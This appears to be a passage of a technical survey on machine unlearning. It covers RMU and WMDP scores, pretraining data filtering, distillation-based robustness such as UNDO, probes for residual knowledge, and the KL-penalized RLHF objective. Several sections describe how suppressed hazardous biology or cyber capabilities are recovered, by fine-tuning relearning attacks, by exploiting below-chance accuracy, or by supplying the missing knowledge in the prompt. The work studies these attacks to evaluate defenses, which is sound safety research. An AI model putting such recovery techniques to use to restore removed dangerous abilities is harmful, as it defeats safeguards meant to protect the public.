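Li and colleagues used a forget set of biology papers and passages from code repositories on the same topics as the WMDP questions, but not the questions themselves. These texts were a sample of a larger field, so there was no retrained model to compare with. Yoon and colleagues therefore say that WMDP measures suppression of a capability, not deletion of data.

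### Scrambling the model's activations

The unlearning method that Li and colleagues proposed, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), changes a model's activations. These are the numbers that a network computes at each layer for each token, a word or piece of a word. RMU picks one layer and minimizes

L = L_forget + α · L_retain, with

L_forget = average of ‖a(t) − c·u‖² over the tokens t of the forget set,

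L_retain = average of ‖a(t) − a_original(t)‖² over the tokens t of the retain set.

a(t) is the changed model's activation for token t at that layer, and a_original(t) is the original model's. The direction u is a list of random numbers between 0 and 1, rescaled to length 1, which RMU keeps fixed throughout training. The constant c sets the target vector's length, and α sets the weight of the second term.

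Suppose activations had only two numbers, with u = (0.6, 0.8) and c = 6, so the target is (3.6, 4.8). If a token from a virology paper has the activation (1, −2), it adds 2.6² + 6.8² = 53 to the forget sum, and training moves the activation toward the target. A token from an ordinary article with the same activation adds nothing to the retain sum as long as training leaves its activation unchanged. If the forget sum reached zero, every token of hazardous text would have the same activation at this layer, and later layers would have no information to distinguish one question from another. Unlike the loss in gradient ascent, this loss has a minimum at which training can stop.

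The table shows the accuracy of two models before and after unlearning, and the results of the image-classifier methods SCRUB and SSD. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and MT-Bench rates conversation on a scale up to 10.

| Model | MMLU | MT-Bench | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 58.1% | 7.33 | 63.7% | 44.0% |
| with SCRUB | 51.2% | 1.43 | 43.8% | 39.3% |
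| with SSD | 40.7% | 5.48 | 50.2% | 35.0% |
| with RMU | 57.1% | 7.10 | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Yi-34B | 72.6% | 7.65 | 75.3% | 49.7% |
| with RMU | 70.6% | 7.59 | 30.7% | 29.0% |

RMU reduced both models' accuracy to close to the 25% expected from guessing, and lowered their MMLU scores by one or two points. Simple classifiers trained on the changed models' activations also picked the right answers only slightly more often than chance.

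The models' overall MMLU scores dropped only slightly, but their scores dropped more in neighboring subjects, introductory virology and computer security. The retain set was general Wikipedia text, which does not show where introductory virology ends and hazardous virology begins. Li and colleagues had collected harmless biology papers for this purpose, but RMU worked better when the retained text was clearly different from the forget set. They did not try to remove the chemistry knowledge because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage.

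RMU uses a reference model only for ordinary text, where the second term keeps the activations close to the original model's. On hazardous text, the target is a random vector, which a model would not produce just because it had never been trained on the papers. Yoon and colleagues class such methods as "obfuscation". When Li and colleagues attacked a model changed with an earlier version of the method, it wrote gibberish, whereas a model without that training would presumably write fluent but incorrect text.

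### Removal methods in 2025 and 2026

Li and colleagues assumed that a company would apply RMU just before offering a model through its own servers, and they excluded later fine-tuning from their threat model. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it further, and later work has concentrated on this case. An analysis on the forum LessWrong, *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, reaches the conclusion stated in its title. Rathi and Radford (2026) write in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that current unlearning methods fail after a few steps of adversarial fine-tuning.

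*Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]* describes hundreds of small experiments. Almost every method made the model bad at predicting the forget set, but fine-tuning usually restored the ability almost at once. The researchers suspect that most methods damage more than the knowledge they target. When they made a model forget that Paris is the capital of France, it also forgot that Rome is the capital of Italy about 75% as strongly, perhaps because it had mostly lost the use of the word "capital". Retraining on almost anything related could repair that kind of damage and also restore the fact about Paris.

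Researchers got better results by changing a weight only when the change that hurts performance on the forget set does not also hurt performance on the retain set. With a later refinement, accuracy on the WMDP benchmark fell from 40% to 28% with hardly any loss on general text, and the drop persisted after one kind of further training. Even so, these methods only increase the effort an attacker needs to recover the knowledge.

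The way researchers measure success has changed less. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) and *UnlearningSoup* (2026) still use accuracy on WMDP and MMLU and start from Zephyr-7B, a small model from 2023. *UnlearningSoup* combines the biology and cybersecurity scores into one number, √((bio² + cyber²)/2), which is 29.7 for the RMU result above. Lower scores count as better, so a model that never chose the right answer would score 0 and rank above a model that guesses, which would score 25.

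### Why 0% is worse than 25%

A model that knows nothing about the answers to WMDP's 1,273 four-choice biology questions should get about a quarter of them right. Guessing gives 318 right answers on average, with a standard deviation of √(1,273 · 0.25 · 0.75), or about 15. A model that gets 15% right has 191 right answers, more than eight standard deviations below that average. The probability of guessing so badly is far below one in a trillion. To avoid the right answers that consistently, the model has to use some information that distinguishes them from the wrong ones.

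An attacker can use below-chance accuracy to find right answers. If a model answers four-option questions correctly with probability a, an attacker who rejects its choice and guesses among the other three options is right with probability (1 − a)/3. That is 25% if the model guesses at random and 33% if it is never right. An attacker who sees the probabilities of all four options may do much better. If training has pushed the right answer to the bottom of the ranking on 80% of questions, choosing the lowest-ranked option gives 80% accuracy. The model's low accuracy then hides knowledge that an attacker can still recover, much as SCRUB's high error on the deleted dog images revealed which ones had been deleted.

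However, the information need not be knowledge of biology. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the WMDP biology questions right. The other three options share the remaining 54%, or 18% each on average. A model that avoided the longest answer could therefore score around 18% without knowing any biology. A score of 5% would be much harder to explain this way.

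A model that never read a virology paper may score above 25% through the same shortcut, by recognizing a test writer's habits or ruling out an option using ordinary biology. Someone has to train such a model to find out what it would score.

### Training a model without the material

O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, with or without documents on hazardous biology. The training runs cost up to $476,000 in total.

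Both filters used a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms that a language model extracted from the papers in Li and colleagues' forget set. The strong filter removed every document with at least two of these terms, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. The weak filter did the same in that stage, but for the last 50 billion tokens it removed a flagged document only if a small classifier also labeled it as being about hazardous biology. Other documents replaced the removed ones, so all models trained on the same amount of text. Running the classifier on every flagged document in both stages would have added only 0.83% to the training computation.

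O'Brien and colleagues also made the test harder to pass by guessing. In one version, they removed 405 questions that three other language models had all answered correctly from the four options alone, without the question. In another, they gave the model each option separately after the question, calculated the probability it assigned to that option, adjusted for length, and counted the most probable option as its answer.

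| Model | All biology questions | Without the 405 guessable questions | Options scored separately | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 43.2% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 34.7% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 33.9% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

On the full set of questions, models trained on data with most of the material filtered out scored about 40%, while RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's score to 31.2%. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but Zephyr's higher MMLU score suggests that a filtered Zephyr would have scored above 40%. If the goal is to match a filtered model, RMU probably went too far, because scrambling a model's activations removes its test-taking skill on these questions as well as its knowledge. RMU did better than filtering if the goal is to make the score as low as possible.

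When the models had to score each option separately, the filtered models scored within about one and a half standard errors of chance, which is 25%. A developer who aims for chance on this version of the test is therefore also aiming for roughly what a model without the material would do. This is a good reason to prefer this version to the usual format.

O'Brien and colleagues checked whether the filtered models scored lower only because they had seen too few multiple-choice questions. After further training on almost 99,000 unrelated documents in that format, the filtered and unfiltered models both improved by about two points on the harder questions, and the gap between them stayed the same.

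The filtered model's quality as a reference depends on its filter. On a test set that included ordinary web text, the blocklist caught 98% of the documents on hazardous biology, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were about that topic. The strongly filtered model therefore lacks much of the permitted biology too. A different blocklist would give a different reference, just as a different choice of S_full would in Triantafillou and colleagues' definition.

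### Teaching the filtered model what it missed

The filtered models' main advantage was that they resisted attempts to restore the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained them on the papers from the forget set for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, whereas earlier defenses had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

They compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method related to RMU. Circuit breaking changes a trained model's activations on harmful text so that they point in a direction unrelated to the original. Before any further training, circuit breaking gave lower scores than filtering in the usual multiple-choice format. But further training on general Wikipedia text without hazardous biology quickly undid circuit breaking, while the filtered models' scores stayed the same.

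These 10,000 steps took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, which a determined attacker could manage. O'Brien and colleagues concede this but think collecting good training material would be harder, since the attack used papers that experts had already selected. The models were also small, and their knowledge was weak even without filtering.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to make the models score lower than models that simply lacked the knowledge, by adding documents containing false biology to the last stage of training. These documents often raised the scores instead. The researchers suspect that any text resembling biology writing helped the models exploit patterns in the questions.

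### Filtering words instead of documents

A document filter has to delete a whole article to remove one hazardous paragraph. But a model can learn even from a few words. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some French from phrases quoted in English documents, so they filtered individual tokens instead. In one version, the unwanted tokens stayed in the text, but the model was not trained to predict them. The other version also replaced those tokens with a placeholder.

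The researchers used models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, which are too small to test for dangerous abilities, so they removed medical knowledge as a stand-in and tried to preserve biology. They measured the effect by how much computation an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. At the largest size, an unfiltered model needed less than 1/7,000 of the computation used to train the model with replaced words, and about 1/30 of the computation used to train the model with filtered documents. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in other subjects, and the effect of filtering grew with model size.

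Filtering the training data produces the kind of reference model that a matching target would use, but Rathi and Radford say they aim to weaken the unwanted ability as much as possible. Both targets lead to the same training run here unless a developer can go further than filtering, for example by adding circuit breaking, which made O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models more resistant to several attacks.

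A model may not need to know a dangerous subject to refuse questions about it. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, models trained with token filtering learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered models did. Other researchers had found the opposite for toxic language. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts, which come from few documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can show without special knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise finds filtering more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrower behaviors.

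A related approach, gradient routing, is meant to confine an ability to a known part of the network during training. If that works, the developer can delete that part afterwards. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that some alternatives to filtering can produce two models, one with the dual-use ability for trusted users and one without. With filtering, a developer who wants both has to pay for two training runs.

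Developers of biological models already filter their training data. The data for Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, leaves out viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. Practice varies among developers of language models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) lists filters for duplicates, sexual content and personal data, and leaves "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" to future training.

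### Telling the model what it never learned

Even a perfect match with a filtered model may not give the developer what they want. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, point out that a language model can use information from its prompt. Suppose a developer removes everything about tigers but leaves cats and zebras. The model retains the concepts "big" and "striped", which it needs for zebras. If a user tells it that a tiger is a big striped cat, it can then reason about tigers. Removing "striped" as well would damage its knowledge of zebras.

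Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also have to filter a model's inputs and outputs. They admit that such filters are imperfect and that an attacker can learn from a refusal which requests are on the right track. Their paper reports no experiments, but O'Brien and colleagues tested the idea. They wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. Models trained on filtered data did well when they had the abstract. Models with circuit breaking did not, so suppression gave protection here that filtering the training data could not. No defense withstood further training combined with the abstract.

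A filtered model's ability to use hazardous information it is given poses less risk when the user has to supply that information. As O'Brien and colleagues note, a user who can already find the right paper gains less from a model that restates it. The risk is greater if the model can search for papers itself and combine many of them. The same ability can also be useful, since a company could give vetted researchers a version connected to a restricted library while everyone else uses the filtered model without it.

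### Working out what the filter removed

A model may also infer a missing fact from permitted data during training. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested this by giving cities code names. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements per city, such as the distance from "City 50337" to Sydney. None of the statements named the hidden city. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometers away, and the researchers added noise to the distances. Afterwards, without writing out any reasoning, the model could often identify City 50337 as Paris and answer questions about its country and food.

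If a filter removed every statement of a hazardous fact but left enough hints, a reference model trained on the remaining data could still learn the fact. Matching that model would then leave the fact in place, just as differential privacy permits a conclusion about Alice's health that follows from other people's records. To remove the fact, a developer would have to filter out the hints too, including harmless material like the distances between cities.

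The experiment only partly resembles that situation. Thousands of statements about a single hidden city provide much denser clues than a filter would normally leave behind, and the models failed on some of the more complex tasks. Treutlein and colleagues do not establish how far the ability extends to harder facts. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task they gave to both, and the strongest models are now far ahead of both.

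## Same outputs as a model that never learned, different weights

O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models were slow to learn the biology left out of their training data. A developer who has already trained a model on everything might hope to get the same protection by training it to copy a filtered model's outputs. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested this under ideal conditions, because they had a filtered model to copy, whereas datamodel matching has to predict such a model's outputs.

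### Copying a model that never saw Korean

Lee and colleagues trained every model from scratch, so they knew what was in each one's training data. They ran the experiment once with languages and once with arithmetic.

| | Language | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to keep | English | addition and subtraction |
| Ability to remove | Korean | multiplication and division |
| Model size | 100 million parameters | 300 million parameters |
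| Training of the original model | 1 billion tokens of English, 1 billion of Korean | all four operations and English text |
| Training of the reference model | 1 billion tokens of English | addition, subtraction and more English text |

Their paper calls the original model in this table the "reference model" and the clean one, like Georgiev and colleagues, the "oracle".

The researchers trained the original model to minimize KL(reference‖original) for each next token, on the same kinds of text it had first learned from, including the Korean or the multiplication problems. The divergence fell almost to zero. They also trained a randomly initialized network of the same size to copy the reference model in the same way. To test relearning, they then trained the matched original model, the new network and the reference model on the removed material for 500 steps. They repeated this test with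 ten learning rates and took the best result at each step, as a determined attacker would.

The matched original model regained the ability much faster than the other two, in both experiments and at every learning rate. The fresh student learned about as slowly as the reference model. Since the student had copied the same outputs, the copying can't have caused the fast relearning, which must come from the weights that the matched model kept from its first training.

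### Why equal outputs can hide a difference

A toy model with two weights, u and v, shows how this can happen. Its output for an input x is u·v·x, and the removed ability is to return x, which requires uv = 1. One version has u = 0 and v = 1, and another has u = 0.1 and v = 0. Both output 0 for every input. Both versions then train on the example x = 1, with the loss ½(uv − 1)² and a step size of 0.1. Each step adds 0.1·(1 − uv)·v to u and 0.1·(1 − uv)·u to v.

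After one step, the product uv is 0.1 in the first version and 0.001 in the second. The first version passes 0.5 after six steps and the second after about thirty. The first is faster because one of its two weights was still in place, so training only had to restore the other. In a later essay, *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee explains the language-model result similarly, saying that further training reconnects inputs to structure that is still there, which takes less change than rebuilding it.

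The toy versions agree on every possible input. Lee and colleagues could not establish this for their models because they measured the divergence on text like the training text, so the matched model might still have differed from the reference on an unusual prompt. But even agreement on every prompt would not have guaranteed slow relearning.

A match in weights in the (ε, δ) sense would have ruled out the fast relearning, because that guarantee also covers anything computed from the weights, including the result of further training. The fast relearning therefore shows that the weights differed, even though the outputs were nearly the same.

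### What counts as fast

A relearning test needs a comparison, because any model will learn some Korean from Korean text. In the discussion of its forum post *distillation robustifies unlearning*, Lee's team reports that the arithmetic reference model reached about 50% on the removed operations under the strongest attack. A matched model should therefore still relearn, but as slowly as the reference.

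Deeb and Roger proposed a protocol in 2024 that doesn't need a clean model. The attacker trains the model on some of the removed facts, then tests it on others that can't be inferred from them. If the model also recovers the facts it wasn't trained on, they must still have been in the weights. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) uses this protocol and reports the highest smoothed accuracy the attack reaches, since accuracy can fall again if the attacker trains for too long.

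Ordinary forgetting leaves similar traces. *Lost but not erased* (2026) studied speech models that had learned one language and then switched to another, as a child adopted abroad might. These models had an advantage in relearning the first language. The researchers swapped layers between these models and others to find where the advantage was stored.

### Learning from a teacher that hides what it knows

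Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. Developers commonly use it to make a smaller, cheaper copy of a large model. The fresh student had relearned the unwanted behavior slowly after distillation from a clean teacher, one that never learned the behavior. But a developer with a clean teacher could simply release it, so Lee and colleagues tried a teacher in which the behavior had only been suppressed.

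They suppressed the original model with RMU, with gradient ascent combined with training on the retain set, or with MaxEnt, which trains a model to give all next tokens equal probability on the forget set. They then used the original training text to distill this suppressed model, the teacher, into a randomly initialized student. The students always relearned more slowly than their teachers, and some came close to the reference model. The weakest result was RMU on arithmetic, where the teacher solved 62% of the addition and subtraction problems and still solved 6.8% of the problems it was meant to forget, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the MaxEnt teacher.

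These teachers were trained to suppress Korean, not to imitate a model that had never seen it. MaxEnt's loss on Korean rose to 12.4, about what a uniform guess over the model's roughly 256,000 tokens would give, and gradient ascent drove it above 30. Yet after distillation, the students could relearn Korean almost as slowly as the reference, while the original model relearned it faster even when its outputs had matched the reference's. The network's starting weights affected relearning more than how closely its outputs matched.

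The teacher does have to suppress the ability wherever it would show in its outputs. In a preliminary test with simple stories, Lee's team removed the unwanted material from the distillation text but left the teacher unsuppressed, and the student acquired the ability anyway. The team attributes this to the teacher's probabilities, which contain more information than the text does. Suppose a company has data centers in two cities, one public and one secret. When a permitted sentence names the public city, a teacher that has learned both locations also gives some probability to the secret one, and the student learns from that.

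In the same discussion, Fabien Roger, who worked on the relearning protocol, questioned whether the suppression step adds much. He suggested that a developer could instead label a little data, train a classifier on it, and use the classifier to decide which tokens the student should not learn. He expected this to work about as well as distilling an RMU model, which he thought behaves normally except on text it classifies as harmful. The team thought small differences on harmless text might matter but had not tested this.

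### Damaging the network only partly

Distilling into a random network costs about as much as training one. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), which starts the student from a damaged copy of the suppressed model:

θ_perturbed = (1 − α) · θ_suppressed + α · β · N.

N is random noise of the kind used to initialize a new network, α sets how much of each old weight to replace, and β scales the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, an old weight of 0.50 and a noise value of 0.20 give a new weight of 0.4 · 0.50 + 0.6 · 0.1 · 0.20 = 0.212. If α and β are both 1, the student is a fresh network. Distillation then trains the student, usually until it recovers 95% of the teacher's performance on the retained abilities.

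Larger values of α made the model more robust but increased the computation needed for the repair, while β mattered much less. In the language experiment, even α = 0.2 slowed relearning noticeably, but arithmetic needed at least 0.55. At its strongest, UNDO was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60 to 80% of the computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires sorting all of it.

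Roger called the method "brutally expensive" because getting halfway from the suppressed model's robustness to the filtered model's took about 30% of the computation of retraining. The team replied that no such intermediate option had existed before, and that its percentages may be too high because the original training runs were short. A company that already plans to distill a model would need much less additional computation.

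The WMDP result was weaker. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion parameters, using α = 0.25 and no noise, which shrinks every weight by a quarter. Relearning became slower for both biology and cybersecurity, but the MMLU score fell from 55% to 49%. Other methods offered a similar trade-off between robustness and general ability. After stronger damage, the score recovered to only 37% at α = 0.35 and 25%, the level of guessing, at α = 0.6. Lee and colleagues attribute this to distilling on 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the amount in the original training. That is plausible, but nobody has yet shown in this setting that more text would restore the lost performance.

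In his essay, Lee doubts that any method that uses little compute can robustly remove an ability from an ordinary network, because the same weights support many abilities at once. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) gives some evidence against this. It reports 50 unlearning runs on WMDP, each followed by the same fine-tuning attack. The attack usually reversed only the unlearning that happened after the loss on retained text had risen by more than 0.1%. Using a single type of attack is a weaker test than taking the best attack across ten learning rates and comparing the result with a clean model, but the finding suggests that careful unlearning can do more than hide an ability.

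### Looking inside the network

Researchers can also check a model's internal activations for remaining knowledge without retraining the whole model. They often use a linear probe, a new last layer trained on the frozen activations of the layer before it. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) removed one CIFAR-10 class from a classifier. After training on random labels, the classifier never recognized the class, but a probe still did so 92% of the time, compared with 94% for the original model. Changing only the last layer was enough to bring accuracy on the class to zero.

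But the probe was also right 77% of the time on a model retrained without the class. Features that distinguish cats from trucks also help with dogs, and the probe's own training supplies the missing label. So only the difference between 92% and 77% is evidence that something remained. SCRUB's 75% is below the retrained model's score, so it provides no such evidence. Gao and colleagues nevertheless try to push probe accuracy below the retrained model's, and one of their combinations reaches 31%. The choice between matching a reference model and minimizing therefore applies to a network's internal representations too.

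Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, used ten retrained models as the reference to allow for variation between training runs. They measured similarity with centered kernel alignment, which compares which images two networks represent as alike. A score of 1 means the patterns agree completely. They then retrained each model on five images of the deleted class until it recognized 90% of new images of that class.

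| Model | Similarity to retrained models on deleted images | Epochs to relearn | Runs that relearned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.80 | 44–48 | 7 of 10 |
| POUR-D | 0.63 | 15–16 | 2 of 3 |
| SSD | 0.60 | 25–35 | 3 of 3 |
| SCRUB | 0.52 | 4–5 | 3 of 3 |
| Amnesiac | 0.09 | not reached | 0 of 3 |

All four unlearning methods cut accuracy on the forgotten class to about zero, but the resulting models were less similar internally to the retrained models than the retrained models were to one another. This similarity did not predict how quickly a model relearned the class. POUR-D, which works directly on the internal representations, was the most similar of the four but still relearned the class sooner than SSD. Amnesiac was the least similar and did not relearn it within the time allowed, so a large internal difference is not necessarily leftover knowledge. SCRUB's speed is misleading because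 by the time it had relearned the class, it got every image from the other classes wrong.

For language models, *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) finds that unlearning hardly changes the activations in the first two-thirds of the layers. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) tried to read removed facts from earlier layers. They trained a new output layer on 80% of the forget-set questions and tested it on the rest. When asked what year Paul O'Grady hosted a certain stag party, a model unlearned with NPO answered 2004, but the new output layer, attached three layers before the end, gave the correct answer, 2005. Their theorem describes how a model can contain a fact that never affects its output. If shifting the activations in some direction raises the scores of all possible next tokens by the same amount, the probabilities stay the same, so that direction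 can carry the fact.

Reisizadeh and colleagues did not run their probes on a retrained model, so their results don't show how much of the recovered information the probes would also find there. The opposite error, pushing accuracy below chance, also occurs inside language models. In *Erase or Hide?* (2025), an unlearned model's inner layers gave the right answer only about 20% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and this below-chance accuracy is itself a trace of the removed knowledge.

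### When matching the outputs is enough

Lee's attack requires changing the weights. If a company keeps the weights on its own servers and customers can only send prompts, a model that matches the reference's outputs gives them almost nothing the reference would not. Lee accepts that suppression may be enough in that case, depending on the risk.

But the match has to cover all the answers a model might give, not just the most likely one. Reisizadeh and colleagues found that on TOFU, a model unlearned with NPO scored 18.6% when it answered once and 75.9% when they sampled 64 answers and looked for the fact among them. Some of those hits may be lucky guesses, so the right comparison is a retrained model. *Divergence Decoding* (2026) makes that comparison and reports that its distilled model leaks no more under repeated sampling than a retrained one.

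The protection ends if the company publishes the weights, someone steals them, or the company lets customers fine-tune the model through the interface. The company's own later training could also bring the ability back if the new data contains related material.

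## RLHF: raising reward while staying close to the starting model

The reference model in RLHF is the starting model, whose fluency and variety developers want to keep while they change what it tends to say.

RLHF begins with people comparing pairs of answers. The developer trains a reward model to predict which answer people prefer, then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A KL penalty on this last step discourages the language model from moving far from the starting model. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) describes this penalty as the most popular safeguard of its kind. Most RLHF implementations include it as of 2026, although some developers of reasoning models leave it out.

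### The objective and its solution

Let π₀(x) be the probability that the starting model gives answer x to some prompt, π(x) the probability under the model in training, and r(x) the reward. Training tries to maximize

J(π) = (average of r(x) when π writes the answers) − β · KL(π‖π₀).

The constant β sets how heavily the objective penalizes divergence from the starting model. With β = 0.5, a change that adds one nat of KL divergence (the unit when using natural logarithms) must raise the reward by at least half a point to be worthwhile.

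This problem has an exact solution. Define a new distribution

π\*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) over all answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x) = β · [ln π\*(x) − ln π₀(x) + ln Z].

If we substitute this into J, the terms with ln π₀ cancel, and what remains is

J(π) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π‖π\*).

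Z does not depend on π, and the KL term reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π\*. The best possible model is therefore π\*, the starting model with each answer's probability reweighted by exp(r/β). So RLHF does have a model to match, π\*, which the developer constructs from the starting model and the reward.

### An example with insults

Suppose the starting model insults the user in 2% of its answers, the reward is −2 for an insult and 0 for anything else, and β is 0.5. Insults then get the weight 0.02 · e⁻⁴ = 0.00037, and all other answers together keep their weight of 0.98. Dividing by the sum gives insults a probability of about 0.04%, or one answer in 2,700 instead of one in 50. This probability can't reach zero for any positive β, because the exponential of a finite number is always positive.

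The table shows the exact optimum for other values of β.

| β | Insults | KL(optimum‖starting model) | KL(starting model‖optimum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.64% | 0.0003 | 0.0004 |
| 2 | 0.75% | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| 0.5 | 0.04% | 0.018 | 0.060 |
| 0.1 | 0.000000004% | 0.020 | 0.380 |
| approaching 0 | approaching 0% | approaching 0.020 | grows without limit |

RLHF penalizes the divergence in the third column, which levels off at about 0.02. Once insults are rare, making them a million times rarer adds almost nothing to the penalty. The divergence in the fourth column, which puts the reference first, keeps growing. *ARMOR* (2026) reports a related asymmetry in real training runs. Raising β sharply reduced the divergence in the penalized direction, but the divergence in the other direction fell much more slowly because the models had dropped some of the starting model's ways of reasoning.

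A given β does not correspond to any particular rate of insults. With these rewards and β = 0.5, training divides the odds of an insult by e⁴, about 55, whatever they were before. A model that starts at 50% ends at 1.8%, and one that starts at 90% still insults the user in 14% of its answers. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, therefore suggests choosing the rate first and calculating β from it. If acceptable answers earn 1 and all others 0, and the starting model gives acceptable answers with probability A, the optimum gives them with probability μ when

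1/β = ln[μ/(1 − μ)] + ln[(1 − A)/A].

To reach 90% acceptable answers, a developer needs β = 0.23 if the model starts at 10%, and β = 0.45 if it starts at 50%. The developer has to estimate this starting rate, A, first, and can do this by running the starting model on a batch of prompts.

### Very large and very small β

When β is very large, exp(r/β) is close to 1 for every answer, so the optimum is the starting model. For small β, it helps to compare two answers x and y:

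π\*(x)/π\*(y) = [π₀(x)/π₀(y)] · exp([r(x) − r(y)]/β).

If x scores just 0.1 higher than y and β is 0.01, the exponential is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. As β approaches zero, all the probability moves to the answer with the highest reward, or to several answers if they tie.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. They stress that even a reward that captured human preferences perfectly would not prevent it. Maximizing that reward alone would still produce a model that always gives the single best answer, and people want more variety than that from a language model.

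Collapse also happens in practice. In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) trained GPT-2 to write text that a classifier would label "very positive". With the reward alone, the model wrote strings such as "high quality performance high quality performance product". With a KL penalty it wrote fluent sentences, but two of them made up almost 80% of 10,000 samples, and the more common one thanked readers for supporting local journalism. The optimum for a reasonable β would be far more varied, so training had not come close to that optimum.

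### Reward as evidence

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula for π\* as Bayes' rule. The starting model is the prior, a belief about what a good answer looks like before seeing any human judgments. The factor exp(r/β) is the evidence, and π\* is the posterior.

The reading is easiest to follow when exp(r(x)/β) is the probability that a judge accepts answer x. Then π\* is the distribution of the starting model's answers, given that the judge has accepted them. In the insult example, the judge accepts every polite answer and e⁻⁴, or 1.8%, of the insults. Drawing answers from the starting model and discarding the ones the judge rejects would give the same distribution without any training.

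As with any prior, an answer with very low probability under the starting model needs very strong evidence to become common. Reweighting can't make an answer possible if its starting probability is zero, though language models give almost every string some tiny probability.

On this view, a developer first chooses the distribution the model should have and then looks for a way to approximate it. Either step can fail on its own. A reward model that prefers flattery defines the wrong posterior, while the repeated sentences about journalism came from a poor approximation.

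Korbak and colleagues also argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for this kind of training, because maximizing reward without the KL term makes models degenerate, while other methods that match a target distribution work well without being reinforcement learning. But the two descriptions lead to the same objective, so the same model is best under both. The Bayesian description mainly helps in choosing targets and in noticing that there are other ways to approach them. Korbak and colleagues concede that it offers little guidance on settings such as β and doesn't yet explain why reward grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training.

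### Forbidding a behavior and keeping everything else

The Bayesian reading also suggests a way to combine the two targets. A developer can require that an unwanted behavior never occur and that all other answers keep their old proportions. If the starting model shows the behavior with probability p, the target is

π_clean(x) = π₀(x) · b(x) / (1 − p),

where b(x) is 1 if answer x is free of the behavior and 0 if it isn't. Korbak and colleagues use the example of a dialogue system that must never curse. They print the indicator reversed, with b(x) = 1 for text that contains a curse, which would produce a model that does nothing but curse. Their next sentence makes clear that they mean the opposite. The slip reappears in Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), while Khalifa and colleagues, who introduced the formula, have it the right way round.

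The distance from the starting model is easy to calculate. Every answer that π_clean can give is 1/(1 − p) times as likely as before, so the logarithm in the KL divergence is the same for all of them:

KL(π_clean‖π₀) = Σ π_clean(x) · ln[1/(1 − p)] = −ln(1 − p).

For insults with p = 2%, this is 0.0202 nats, the value that the third column of the table approaches. The divergence in the other direction is infinite, because it contains a term π₀(x) · ln[π₀(x)/0] for every insult x. The fully suppressed model in the toy case of the employer's name follows the same formula, with p = 20%.

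No other model without the behavior is closer to the starting model in the direction RLHF uses. For any distribution q that never shows the behavior,

KL(q‖π₀) = KL(q‖π_clean) − ln(1 − p),

and the first term on the right is zero only if q equals π_clean. Consider a model that avoids insults by giving the same refusal to everything. If the starting model would have written that refusal with probability 0.1%, the divergence is ln(1,000), or 6.9 nats, more than 300 times the minimum.

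Conditioning the starting model in this way does not imitate a model that never learned the behavior. Veiled insults that b(x) does not count become slightly more common, because the 2% of probability that open insults had is spread over all the remaining responses. π_clean would also be the wrong reference for the deletion request in the toy case, because it would never name the employer.

The simplest way to sample from π_clean is to check each answer and draw again if it shows the behavior, which takes 1.02 draws on average in the insult example. Training a model to sample from π_clean without this check is harder. Dymetman proves that with a reward of 1 or 0, the optimum of the RLHF objective approaches π_clean as β approaches zero, because all acceptable answers earn the same reward and so keep their relative probabilities. But a real network may be unable to represent this optimum,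 in which case a small β pushes it toward whichever acceptable answers are easiest to produce.

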